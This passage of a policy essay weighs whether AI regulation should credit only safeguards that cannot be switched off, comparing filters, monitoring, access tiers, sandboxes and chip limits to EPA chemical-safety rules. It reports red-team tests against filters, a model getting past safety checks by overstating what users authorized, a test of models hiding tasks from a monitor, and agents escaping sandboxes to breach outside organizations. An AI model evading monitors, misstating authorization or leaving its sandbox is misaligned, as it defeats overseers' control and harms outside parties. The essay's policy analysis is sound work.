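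Fable 5.1 has a similar two-stage filter for hacking, and Anthropic hired outside firms to attack it. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone, though in four sessions it got one with substantial help from outside the model. 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could use. Gray Swan ran an automated attacker on 200 questions, 100 of them clearly harmful, and got useful information on two of the others.

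These are good results, but Anthropic selected the testers, and real attackers have much more than 74 hours. Anthropic judges that getting past the filters is "extremely difficult, though not impossible."

Like a scrubber, a classifier has to keep running to work. If it stops, the model can go on answering unless the developer has designed the system to stop too. The developer can also turn the classifier off, or make it less strict for some customers.

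### One model with two names

Anthropic did this openly on September 1, 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes them as "the same model, but with different levels of safeguards." Anyone can use Fable, but only vetted people and organizations can use Mythos, which has looser restrictions on biology and computer security.

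When Fable's filter flags a hacking request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. As a result, Anthropic found that Fable scored nearly the same as the older model on hacking tests. With the safeguards off, the same weights produced a working attack in 245 of 250 attempts on known flaws in a version of the Firefox browser. The test left out some of the browser's normal defenses, so real attacks would be harder. Even so, Anthropic controls the setting that determines which level of hacking ability a customer gets.

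The safeguards also reduce the model's usefulness for ordinary work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, Fable scored 55.8 percent and Mythos 60.9 percent. A developer with paying customers will always have some reason to loosen its filters, and Anthropic has adjusted them often:

- In July 2026, it brought back the previous version, Fable 5, with a tighter filter. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that it blocked the technique behind recent US export controls "in over 99% of cases."
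- In September, it loosened the filter for Fable 5.1, which may now look for security flaws in source code. Anthropic expected users of its coding tool to see about 60 percent fewer interruptions.
- In October, it opened its most capable models to more security professionals, with fewer blocks, as Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains.

Each change may have been sensible. The July change made the public safer, and a filter that blocks too much also hinders people who defend computer networks. But a company that can improve a safeguard in a few weeks can weaken it just as quickly.

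The October program has three tiers of access. Anthropic tested its filters on another model, Claude Opus 5.5, which attempted each of ten simulated multi-stage hacking operations five times per setting. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports the results.

| Who is using the model | Attempts blocked | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
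| The general public | 50 of 50 | 0 |
| Approved defenders | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Approved testers, who may simulate attacks | 0 of 50 | 34 |

With no safeguards, the model succeeded 67.6 percent of the time, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). That is practically the same as the 68 percent for approved testers. The filters work for the public but have almost no effect on these tasks for approved testers. Anthropic still blocks those testers from some actions, such as deploying ransomware.

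Limits on access therefore depend on how well a company checks its customers. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes both companies as moving toward selective access for their best hacking models. Anthropic and the US government jointly review each applicant for Anthropic's least restricted tier, which covers power grids and flight systems, but Anthropic still controls whether the limits stay in place.

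The developer also decides which outsiders may examine a model before release. Kelly (2026) reports in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that the UK's AI Security Institute did not get early access to Mythos 5.1, and that this was the first time Anthropic had left it out.

### Monitoring

Developers also record what users and AI agents do, then search the records for misuse, often with another model. Monitoring may come too late to stop the first harmful act, but it lets the developer close an account or fix a weakness before the next one.

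Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found that the model worked around safety checks in rare cases, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. Anthropic says these and similar cases made up less than 0.01 percent of the outputs it monitored. It found no sign that the model was pursuing its own aims.

That figure covers only what the monitor detected. Anthropic also ran a test called LinuxArena, in which a model tries to complete a hidden task without a monitoring model catching it. Mythos 5.1 succeeded 13.9 percent of the time when it could reason before acting and 22 percent when it couldn't. Anthropic had prompted the model to hide as well as it could, so these rates are much higher than one would expect in normal use, but they suggest that a monitor can miss a fair share of deliberate attempts.

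A developer can reduce monitoring through its contracts. Some business customers don't want an AI company to keep their data, and Anthropic lets eligible ones use Fable 5.1 without storing any of it. It plans to replace this arrangement with one in which customers keep the records on cloud servers they control and, by default, do any human review themselves. Anthropic believes this will still detect misuse, but customers would control part of a safeguard meant to monitor them.

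### Cutting off the network

A developer can keep an AI agent off the internet so that it can't harm outside systems. The simplest way is to run it on a computer with no network connection, a safeguard that doesn't depend on anything else working. Most test environments instead use software meant to confine the agent to a closed area called a sandbox, which can fail because software has flaws and people configure it wrongly.

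Such failures became a serious problem in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents breached Hugging Face during a test, and Kelly reports that Anthropic admitted its own agents had left test environments and breached outside organizations. Anthropic says the disclosures led it to raise its estimate of catastrophic risk from misbehaving models from "very low" to "low". During outside testing, Mythos 5.1 used a sandbox flaw to read files beyond its limits, an incident Anthropic rated as low in severity.

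The sandboxes were built to contain these agents, so in EPA terms they failed the survival test, much like the water pumps that the fire cut off at the Philadelphia refinery. A computer with no cable or wireless link would do far better, but the developer can still connect it to a network, and has good reason to when an agent needs the web for its work.

### Limits built into chips

Large AI models need thousands of specialized chips, and a chip could carry its own restrictions. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks how people use the chip. The second processor could verify the chip's approximate location or enforce a limit on the total computing used to train one model.

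*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a version in which tampering could make the chip destroy itself. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) covers related ideas, such as chips that produce trustworthy records of how large a computing job was or how long it ran. Those records could help a regulator check a developer's claims without seeing its secrets.

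The second processor needs power, but designers could make the chip stop whenever that processor stops, so a loss of power would also stop any dangerous computing on the chip.

Whether the owner could remove the limit depends on the enclosure and on who controls the firmware, the built-in software that runs the device. The firmware would contain the rules, so whoever can install a new version could presumably loosen them. If the developer could do this, the chip limit would be as easy to remove as a filter. The proposals are interesting because somebody else, such as a group of governments, might hold that power.

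The three reports describe designs and possible uses, so they provide no performance record to compare with the tests of classifiers. Chipmakers could add the mechanism to new chips, but somebody would have to find existing chips through self-reporting, intelligence work or whistleblowers, methods that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes as likely to be less reliable.

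Chip limits also address a different danger than refusals and filters do. A chip can measure how much computing a job uses, but it would be much worse at distinguishing a question about vaccines from one about weapons.

### When the developer publishes the weights

All of this changes if the developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then download the model and run it on their own machines. When a company hosts a model, the weights stay on its servers, and users only send requests and receive answers. O'Brien and colleagues cite estimates that published models were only six to twelve months behind the best hosted ones.

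Classifiers, monitoring and access limits protect a hosted model because every request passes through the company's servers. Anyone who downloads or steals the weights can run the model without these safeguards. Refusal training comes with the weights, but the new holder can remove it with a little further training. Filtering the training data is harder to undo, because the new holder would have to find the missing material and either train the model on it or supply it with each question.

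Publishing a model's weights also means the developer can no longer weaken or repair the refusals in copies that other people already have. Anthropic could add a better filter to Fable 5 in July because every user depended on its servers. If it had published the weights, it could only have offered an improved version and hoped that people switched.

The table applies the three questions to each safeguard. The last two columns both cover removal because that answer depends on who holds the weights.

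| Safeguard | Does anything else have to keep working? | Does it survive the event? | Can a developer hosting the model remove it? | Can someone who has the weights remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous material left out of training | No | Largely, in tests on small models, but not if somebody supplies the information | Yes, with more training or a new model | With difficulty, as far as tests show |
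| Refusal training | No | Against most requests, but not against changes to the weights | Yes, and it may already have a version without refusals | Yes, cheaply |
| Classifiers on requests and answers | Yes | Usually, in company-run and commissioned tests | Yes, with a setting | Yes, by running the model without them |
| Monitoring | Yes | In part, since monitors miss some hidden actions | Yes, including by contract | Yes, by running the model elsewhere |
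| Access limits | Yes | Not against theft or a successful impostor | Yes, by approving more users | They no longer apply |
| Network isolation | Not for an unconnected computer, but yes for a sandbox | Sandboxes have failed, while an unconnected computer should hold | Yes | Yes |
| Limits built into chips | Yes | Unknown, since the designs are proposals | Perhaps not, if someone else controls the firmware | Perhaps not, on chips that have the limit |

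## Should AI rules credit only safeguards that cannot be switched off?

AI rules probably should not go as far as crediting only safeguards that cannot be switched off. A company that hosts its own model can remove nearly every safeguard now in use, so such a rule would give almost no credit today, and it would favor safeguards that are hard to repair. But the reasons behind it are good, and they support ignoring removable safeguards when a regulator decides a model's class and counting them when it decides who may use the model. Well-inspected removable safeguards might also earn a company relief from a few particular duties.

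### What the proposal would mean

Under the proposal, a safeguard lowers a model's designation only if nobody who holds the model, including its developer, can disable or weaken the safeguard without someone else's consent.

The rule has to cover everyone who holds the model because some developers publish their weights. If the test covered only the developer, refusal training would count as permanent even in models whose published weights let strangers remove it cheaply.

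A regulator would also have to decide what "cannot" means. With enough effort, a developer can retrain a model on dangerous material it originally left out of the training data, just as a plant owner can bulldoze a dike. The regulator could ask whether removing a safeguard requires another party's consent, a test that only something like a chip lock controlled by someone else would pass. Or it could ask how much effort removal takes, in which case leaving dangerous material out of the training data might qualify. The consent test is closer to the plain meaning of "cannot be switched off", so the arguments below use it. It is stricter than the EPA's own rule, which credits a dike even though the owner is free to knock it down.

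Nobody appears to have argued in print for or against AI rules that credit only safeguards that cannot be switched off, so most of the reasoning here is new. Writers on AI policy have drawn other lessons from the EPA, and *AI relevant regulatory precedents*, which looks for useful case studies in US regulation, includes the agency. The nearest argument is in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026). It starts from the order of preference in general safety standards, which put inherently safe design first, then guards and protective devices, and instructions to users last. Guards rank below safe design because they can fail or people can get around them, and instructions rank last because users may ignore them.

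Ziosi and colleagues apply the same order to AI, starting with training data and moving outward to the model's behavior and the systems around it. They warn that "reversible or fragile mitigations" can create unjustified confidence and lead companies to release models they shouldn't. Their example is unlearning, a technique that suppresses a model's dangerous knowledge after training but that attackers can often reverse. The paper deliberately describes problems without offering solutions, so it proposes no rule about designations.

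One US definition already goes further than the proposal by giving no credit for safeguards of any kind. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines a group of models that could seriously threaten security or public health, for example by making it much easier for non-experts to build biological weapons. Models meet the definition "even if" users get them with technical safeguards against those uses.

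### Why removability matters

The main argument for the proposal is that a model can keep its designation after the safeguard that justified it is gone. If a filter puts a model in a lightly regulated class in January and the company turns the filter off in March, the model stays in that class until somebody revises the decision. The classification may also have freed the company from the monitoring and outside checks that would have exposed the change. A law could end the classification automatically when the safeguard ends, but somebody would still have to notice that it had ended.

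Companies also have commercial reasons to weaken safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set the model's filters to block many probably harmless requests, because a wide margin makes it harder for a dangerous request to slip through. Customers notice when a filter blocks a harmless request, but nobody sees the attacks it prevents. The company also pays for the filter every day, while most of the harm from a successful attack would fall on other people.

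AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* describes how Ford promoted safety under Robert McNamara but gained no competitive edge from the campaign. Henry Ford II reportedly complained that "McNamara is selling safety, but Chevrolet is selling cars" as he scaled it back. Volvo, the article notes, built its reputation on safety and did well from it. A regulator that gives credit for a removable safeguard is betting that safety will also be good for the company's business.

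In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that AI companies are under "intense competitive pressure" to avoid honest estimates of the risk they create. They wrote the paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of catastrophe from AI. They infer this pressure from gaps in the companies' published policies, which are weak evidence of motive. But a rule that credits removable safeguards requires someone to estimate how well they work, and for now the company mostly makes that estimate.

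The remaining argument is that outsiders can check a fixed property more easily than daily conduct. A tester could examine a model's weights once and record a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the file. If the code is the same a year later, nobody has changed the weights. But a filter runs on the company's servers, where the company can set it differently for each customer and each day.

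This argument is weaker for AI than for chemical plants. An inspector can measure a dike, but Collman and colleagues point out that tests of a model give only a lower bound on what it can do. Ziosi and colleagues add that cost, errors and the many languages of internet text make training data harder to filter than it seems. An unchanged fingerprint would prove that the model is the one the testers saw, but not that they understood it.

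### Objections to the proposal

One objection is that companies would lose a reason to improve the safeguards they actually use, because neither an excellent filter nor a poor one would get any credit.

A company can have reasons to add safeguards even if they don't earn it a lower class. Anthropic says it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards in the month before the launch. It had no prospect of a lower class for doing so, but it needed the filters to sell the model. This incentive works as long as the release depends on the safeguards. It gives a company no reason to protect a model it uses only internally, and little reason to do more than regulators or its own policy require.

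A more serious objection is that a safeguard nobody can remove may also be impossible to fix. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify software flaws. On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic had to cut off foreign nationals, and because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time, it suspended both models for everyone. It trained a new filter, and the government lifted the controls on June 30. Bove (2026) described the outcome as a "fragile truce" in the Fortune article *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. If nobody had been able to change the filter, the weakness would have stayed open, or the model would have stayed off the market.

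Safeguards can also be wrong in the other direction, as in a smaller case reported by Fortune (2026). The day after Fable 5 launched, Anthropic responded to user complaints by agreeing to make visible a safeguard that limited the model's help with building advanced language models. A spokesperson said, "We made the wrong tradeoff."

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes Not Guardrails*, make a similar, more general argument. They compare fixed rules for AI to guardrails and prefer "leashes", flexible rules that require a company to manage its own risks under human oversight. Their comparison also implies that these rules protect nobody if the oversight stops.

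The best reply is that a safeguard that can't be removed could still be changed. A regulator or an independent body could hold the key and approve a repair within days. This would preserve the benefit of outside consent, but the body would have to understand the repair and act quickly, and it could block a good change or approve a bad one. In June the US government and Anthropic took 18 days to settle a single bypass, with both sides under pressure to finish.

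AI also differs from a chemical spill because attackers look for weak points in its safeguards. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) lists the presence of an adversary and the speed of change among the features that set AI risk apart, and recommends borrowing from cybersecurity and finance instead of slower-moving industries. Once somebody finds a way around a fixed AI safeguard and publishes it, the safeguard may stop working everywhere at once.

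This objection counts against permanent credit for removable safeguards as well as fixed ones. A filter that passed its tests in January may be much weaker by June, even if the company never changes it. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model fully proof against such bypasses. The EU's code of practice partly addresses this by requiring a safety margin when a company decides whether a risk is acceptable, to allow for people getting around a safeguard or turning it off. Ziosi and colleagues say companies often leave the margin out.

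The last objection is that distance doesn't limit harm from AI as it does harm from a chemical release. A process qualifies for Program 1, the EPA's lightest tier, because its worst-case release wouldn't reach the public. But a company can sell access to an AI model in most of the world, and a thief can copy it to another continent. Similarly, Collman and colleagues argue that a failed bridge can kill only so many people, but nobody knows the limit for advanced AI.

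Another part of the Clean Air Act classifies plants by how many tons of pollution they could emit, regardless of how close their neighbors live. An AI regulator could similarly classify models by what they can do. But it would need a measure as dependable as tons, and a score on a hacking test is a much poorer guide to harm.

### Written procedures as a test case

The EPA credits written procedures, such as a limit on a tank's contents, even though an operator can break that limit by opening a valve without anyone else's consent. If such a limit can earn credit, the fact that a safeguard can be removed isn't enough reason to deny it credit.

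The credit is defensible because the limit is already in effect before an accident, and because gauges and delivery records show whether the operator kept to it. A filter on an AI model, by contrast, has to recognize a dangerous request when it arrives. A closer equivalent would be a limit on who can use the model or what it can connect to. A company might commit to running a model only for 40 named hospitals, or only on computers with no network connection. An attacker outside the 40 hospitals couldn't use the model through the company, however clever the request, and an inspector could check the list against billing records.

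But small violations matter more with AI. Overfilling a tank of pressurized chlorine by 10 percent increases the worst-case distance by only about 5 percent, whereas if the AI company admits a forty-first customer who is an attacker, the limit may have failed completely. The EPA also relied on the past reliability of written limits at chemical sites. AI companies have only a few years of experience with access limits and have often changed those limits.

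A written limit on an AI model might deserve some credit, but it would need closer supervision than the EPA gives a written limit on how full a tank can be.

### What conditional credit would require

Conditional credit would count a removable safeguard for as long as the company could show that the safeguard was still in place. The EPA has tried this for ordinary air pollution under section 112 of the Clean Air Act, which also contains the chemical accident program.

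A plant is a "major source" of toxic air pollutants if it could emit at least 10 tons a year of one pollutant or 25 tons of several combined. Major sources face the strictest emission standards, while smaller "area sources" may face lighter ones or none. Congress told the EPA to calculate a plant's potential emissions "considering controls". The federal appeals court decision *National Mining Association v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (D.C. Circuit, 1995) recounts a long dispute over what that phrase should mean.

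In the late 1970s, under an earlier version of the law, the EPA ignored even scrubbers and filters when it estimated what a plant could emit. The court rejected that in 1979. The agency then agreed to count limits on a plant's operation, but only if the federal government could enforce them, to make sure plants would run and maintain their equipment properly. Industry groups objected that this left out state and local limits that worked. In 1995 the court sided with them. It ruled that the EPA could ignore ineffective controls, but hadn't justified ignoring "demonstrably effective" ones merely because they weren't federal.

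The case shows that a regulator can credit active equipment while recognizing that someone could switch it off. Both sides agreed that "controls" meant government requirements, not restrictions that an owner adopts voluntarily, so a filter that a company promises in a policy it can rewrite would be a poor candidate for credit. The court also found that the EPA's reluctance to evaluate state and local controls didn't justify ignoring them. An AI regulator might have a better reason for reluctance, since far fewer people know how to evaluate an AI filter than a scrubber, but it would also have far fewer companies to inspect.

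A scrubber gets credit under the rules for routine pollution because that pollution leaves a chimney every day and an inspector can measure whether the scrubber works. It gets none in the worst-case scenario because a catastrophic release is rare and the accident may destroy the scrubber along with the tank. AI has dangers of both kinds. People try to misuse hosted models constantly, so a regulator has plenty of evidence about how well the filters work. A theft of the weights is more like a catastrophic release, because the filters stay behind on the company's servers. Conditional credit therefore makes more sense for duties aimed at everyday misuse than for duties aimed at theft.

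A later change to the pollution rule is a warning. In a proposal that led to a 2020 rule, the EPA said a major source could move to the lighter class at any time by limiting what it could emit, if the limits were "legally and practicably enforceable". In a letter on the 2020 rule published by EDF, an environmental advocacy group, the writers object that large plants can now escape the strict standards and emit up to the threshold.

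Suppose, for example, that a plant would emit 40 tons a year with no equipment, and that the strict standard requires it to capture 98 percent, leaving 0.8 tons. In the lighter class, the plant could legally let its equipment decline until it emitted just under 10 tons, about 12 times as much. An AI company with conditional credit would be similarly tempted to loosen its filter until its model barely qualified for the lighter class. To prevent this, a regulator could require the safeguard to keep performing as well as it did in testing.

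A workable scheme for AI would also need rules for how a company earns credit. *Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes that AI developers should have to prove that their risks are acceptable, as developers in other high-risk industries do. The same burden would suit a company that wants credit for a safeguard. It would name the safeguard and the harm it prevents, submit both to outside testing, and keep records that it couldn't edit without anyone noticing. OpenAI's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), already takes a similar first step. The company works out how a release could plausibly lead to severe harm, then chooses safeguards for each route. Under a credit scheme, a regulator would test that analysis and the chosen safeguards.

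The company would also have to give notice before it weakened the safeguard, and the credit would end when the change took effect. Inspections would have to catch companies that don't give notice. If an inspector visits every three months and always spots changes, a hidden change goes undetected for a month and a half on average. If the inspector spots changes only half the time, the average is four and a half months. With yearly inspections, the figures are six and 18 months. Companies replace AI models so quickly that 18 months could cover most of a model's commercial life.

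Penalties have to be larger when cheating is less likely to be discovered. Suppose a company would earn an extra $20 million by secretly loosening a filter, and expects a one-in-four chance of getting caught. The fine would have to exceed $80 million for the company to lose money on average by cheating. Damage to its reputation would also deter it, but a regulator can't count on that.

The advance notice rule needs an exception for emergency repairs, since a company should be free to tighten a filter at once. The scheme also needs an agreed scale for failures, or a company could lose its credit over a trivial bypass and keep it after a serious one. Anthropic has begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score a bypass by how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily they could use it and how easily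 they could find it. Anthropic says the June bypass would have scored low, because every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. That is the company's judgment of its own product, although it says US government testers found its safeguards "extraordinarily strong."

After the June dispute, Anthropic promised to give government partners early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and to share new safeguards for independent testing. These promises are a useful basis for conditional credit, but the post attaches no penalty to breaking them.

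California has a partial model. In September 2026 the governor signed SB 813, which sets up a voluntary system of independent organizations to assess AI systems, according to the California Senate. A companion law creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, CIO Dive reports. The April 2025 version of SB 813 came closer to conditional credit. According to the law firm Pillsbury, it would have given certified developers a defense in lawsuits over injuries or property damage, and certifiers could have withdrawn certification from systems that stopped complying. This legal protection would not have reduced the duties that apply to a certified model, whereas a process in Program 1 has fewer duties.

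### Four rules applied to one model

An invented model, Alder, shows how the choices differ. Suppose a regulator puts a model in the heavy class if it completes at least 20 of 100 standard hacking exercises. Companies in the heavy class must protect the weights from theft, monitor their own staff's use of the model and accept outside testing before each release. Companies in the light class only file a yearly report.

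With no safeguards, Alder completes 60 exercises. Its developer adds two safeguards:

- The model runs on chips that stop any job after a fixed amount of computing, and the regulator controls the chips' firmware. The 12 longest exercises now fail, which leaves 48.
- A filter blocks 95 percent of the remaining attacks, which leaves about 2. The developer can turn it off.

If the regulator credits no safeguards, it uses the figure of 60. If it credits only safeguards that cannot be removed, it uses 48. If it gives conditional credit, it uses 2, as long as the developer meets the conditions. Under the fourth rule, which copies the EPA's pair of scenarios, the regulator uses the strict figure of 48 to choose the class, and the realistic figure of 2 to plan for likely incidents and decide who may use the model.

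The table follows Alder through three changes. In the first two, the developer loosens the filter to please business customers, so it stops only half the attacks and 24 succeed. In the third, the filter is back at full strength, and the regulator tightens the chip limit so that only 15 exercises would succeed without the filter.

| Situation | Attacks that succeed | No credit | Unremovable only | Conditional credit | EPA-style pair |
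|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 2 | Heavy | Heavy | Light | Heavy, planning figure 2 |
| Filter loosened with notice | 24 | Heavy | Heavy | Heavy from the day of the change | Heavy, planning figure 24 |
| Filter loosened in secret | 24 | Heavy | Heavy | Light until someone finds out | Heavy, planning figure wrong until someone finds out |
| Tighter chip limit | 1 | Heavy | Light | Light | Light, planning figure 1 |

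The first two rules never put Alder in the wrong class because of the filter, but they don't reward the developer for a filter that works. Conditional credit gives the developer a large reward at launch, and a dishonest developer can keep it for months. The EPA-style pair keeps Alder in the heavy class through both changes to the filter, but it gives the developer a reason to maintain the filter only if the planning figure has consequences. The figure has few consequences in the chemical program, since most neighbors never see it. An AI regulator could make it matter more by refusing general release to any model with a high planning figure.

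The last row shows a weakness in all three rules that credit the chip limit. If a thief copies Alder's weights and runs them on ordinary chips, the limit and the filter are both gone, and the copy completes 60 exercises. Yet the light class removes the developer's duty to guard against theft. The chip limit passed the removability test because the developer couldn't switch it off, but it doesn't restrict a copy of the model running on chips without the limit.

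The EPA's survival test would catch this if the regulator treated theft as the accident. A barrier counts only if it still works after the accident, and the chip limit would not work after a theft. The strict figure would then return to 60, and the EPA-style pair would put Alder in the same class as a rule with no credit would.

Conditional credit could still have a limited use if it applied to particular duties instead of the whole class. If inspectors had tested Alder's filter and the developer were legally bound to keep it, the developer might be allowed to skip outside testing before minor updates. It would still have to protect the weights and monitor its staff, because a filter for customers does not stop a thief or an employee with access to the unfiltered model.
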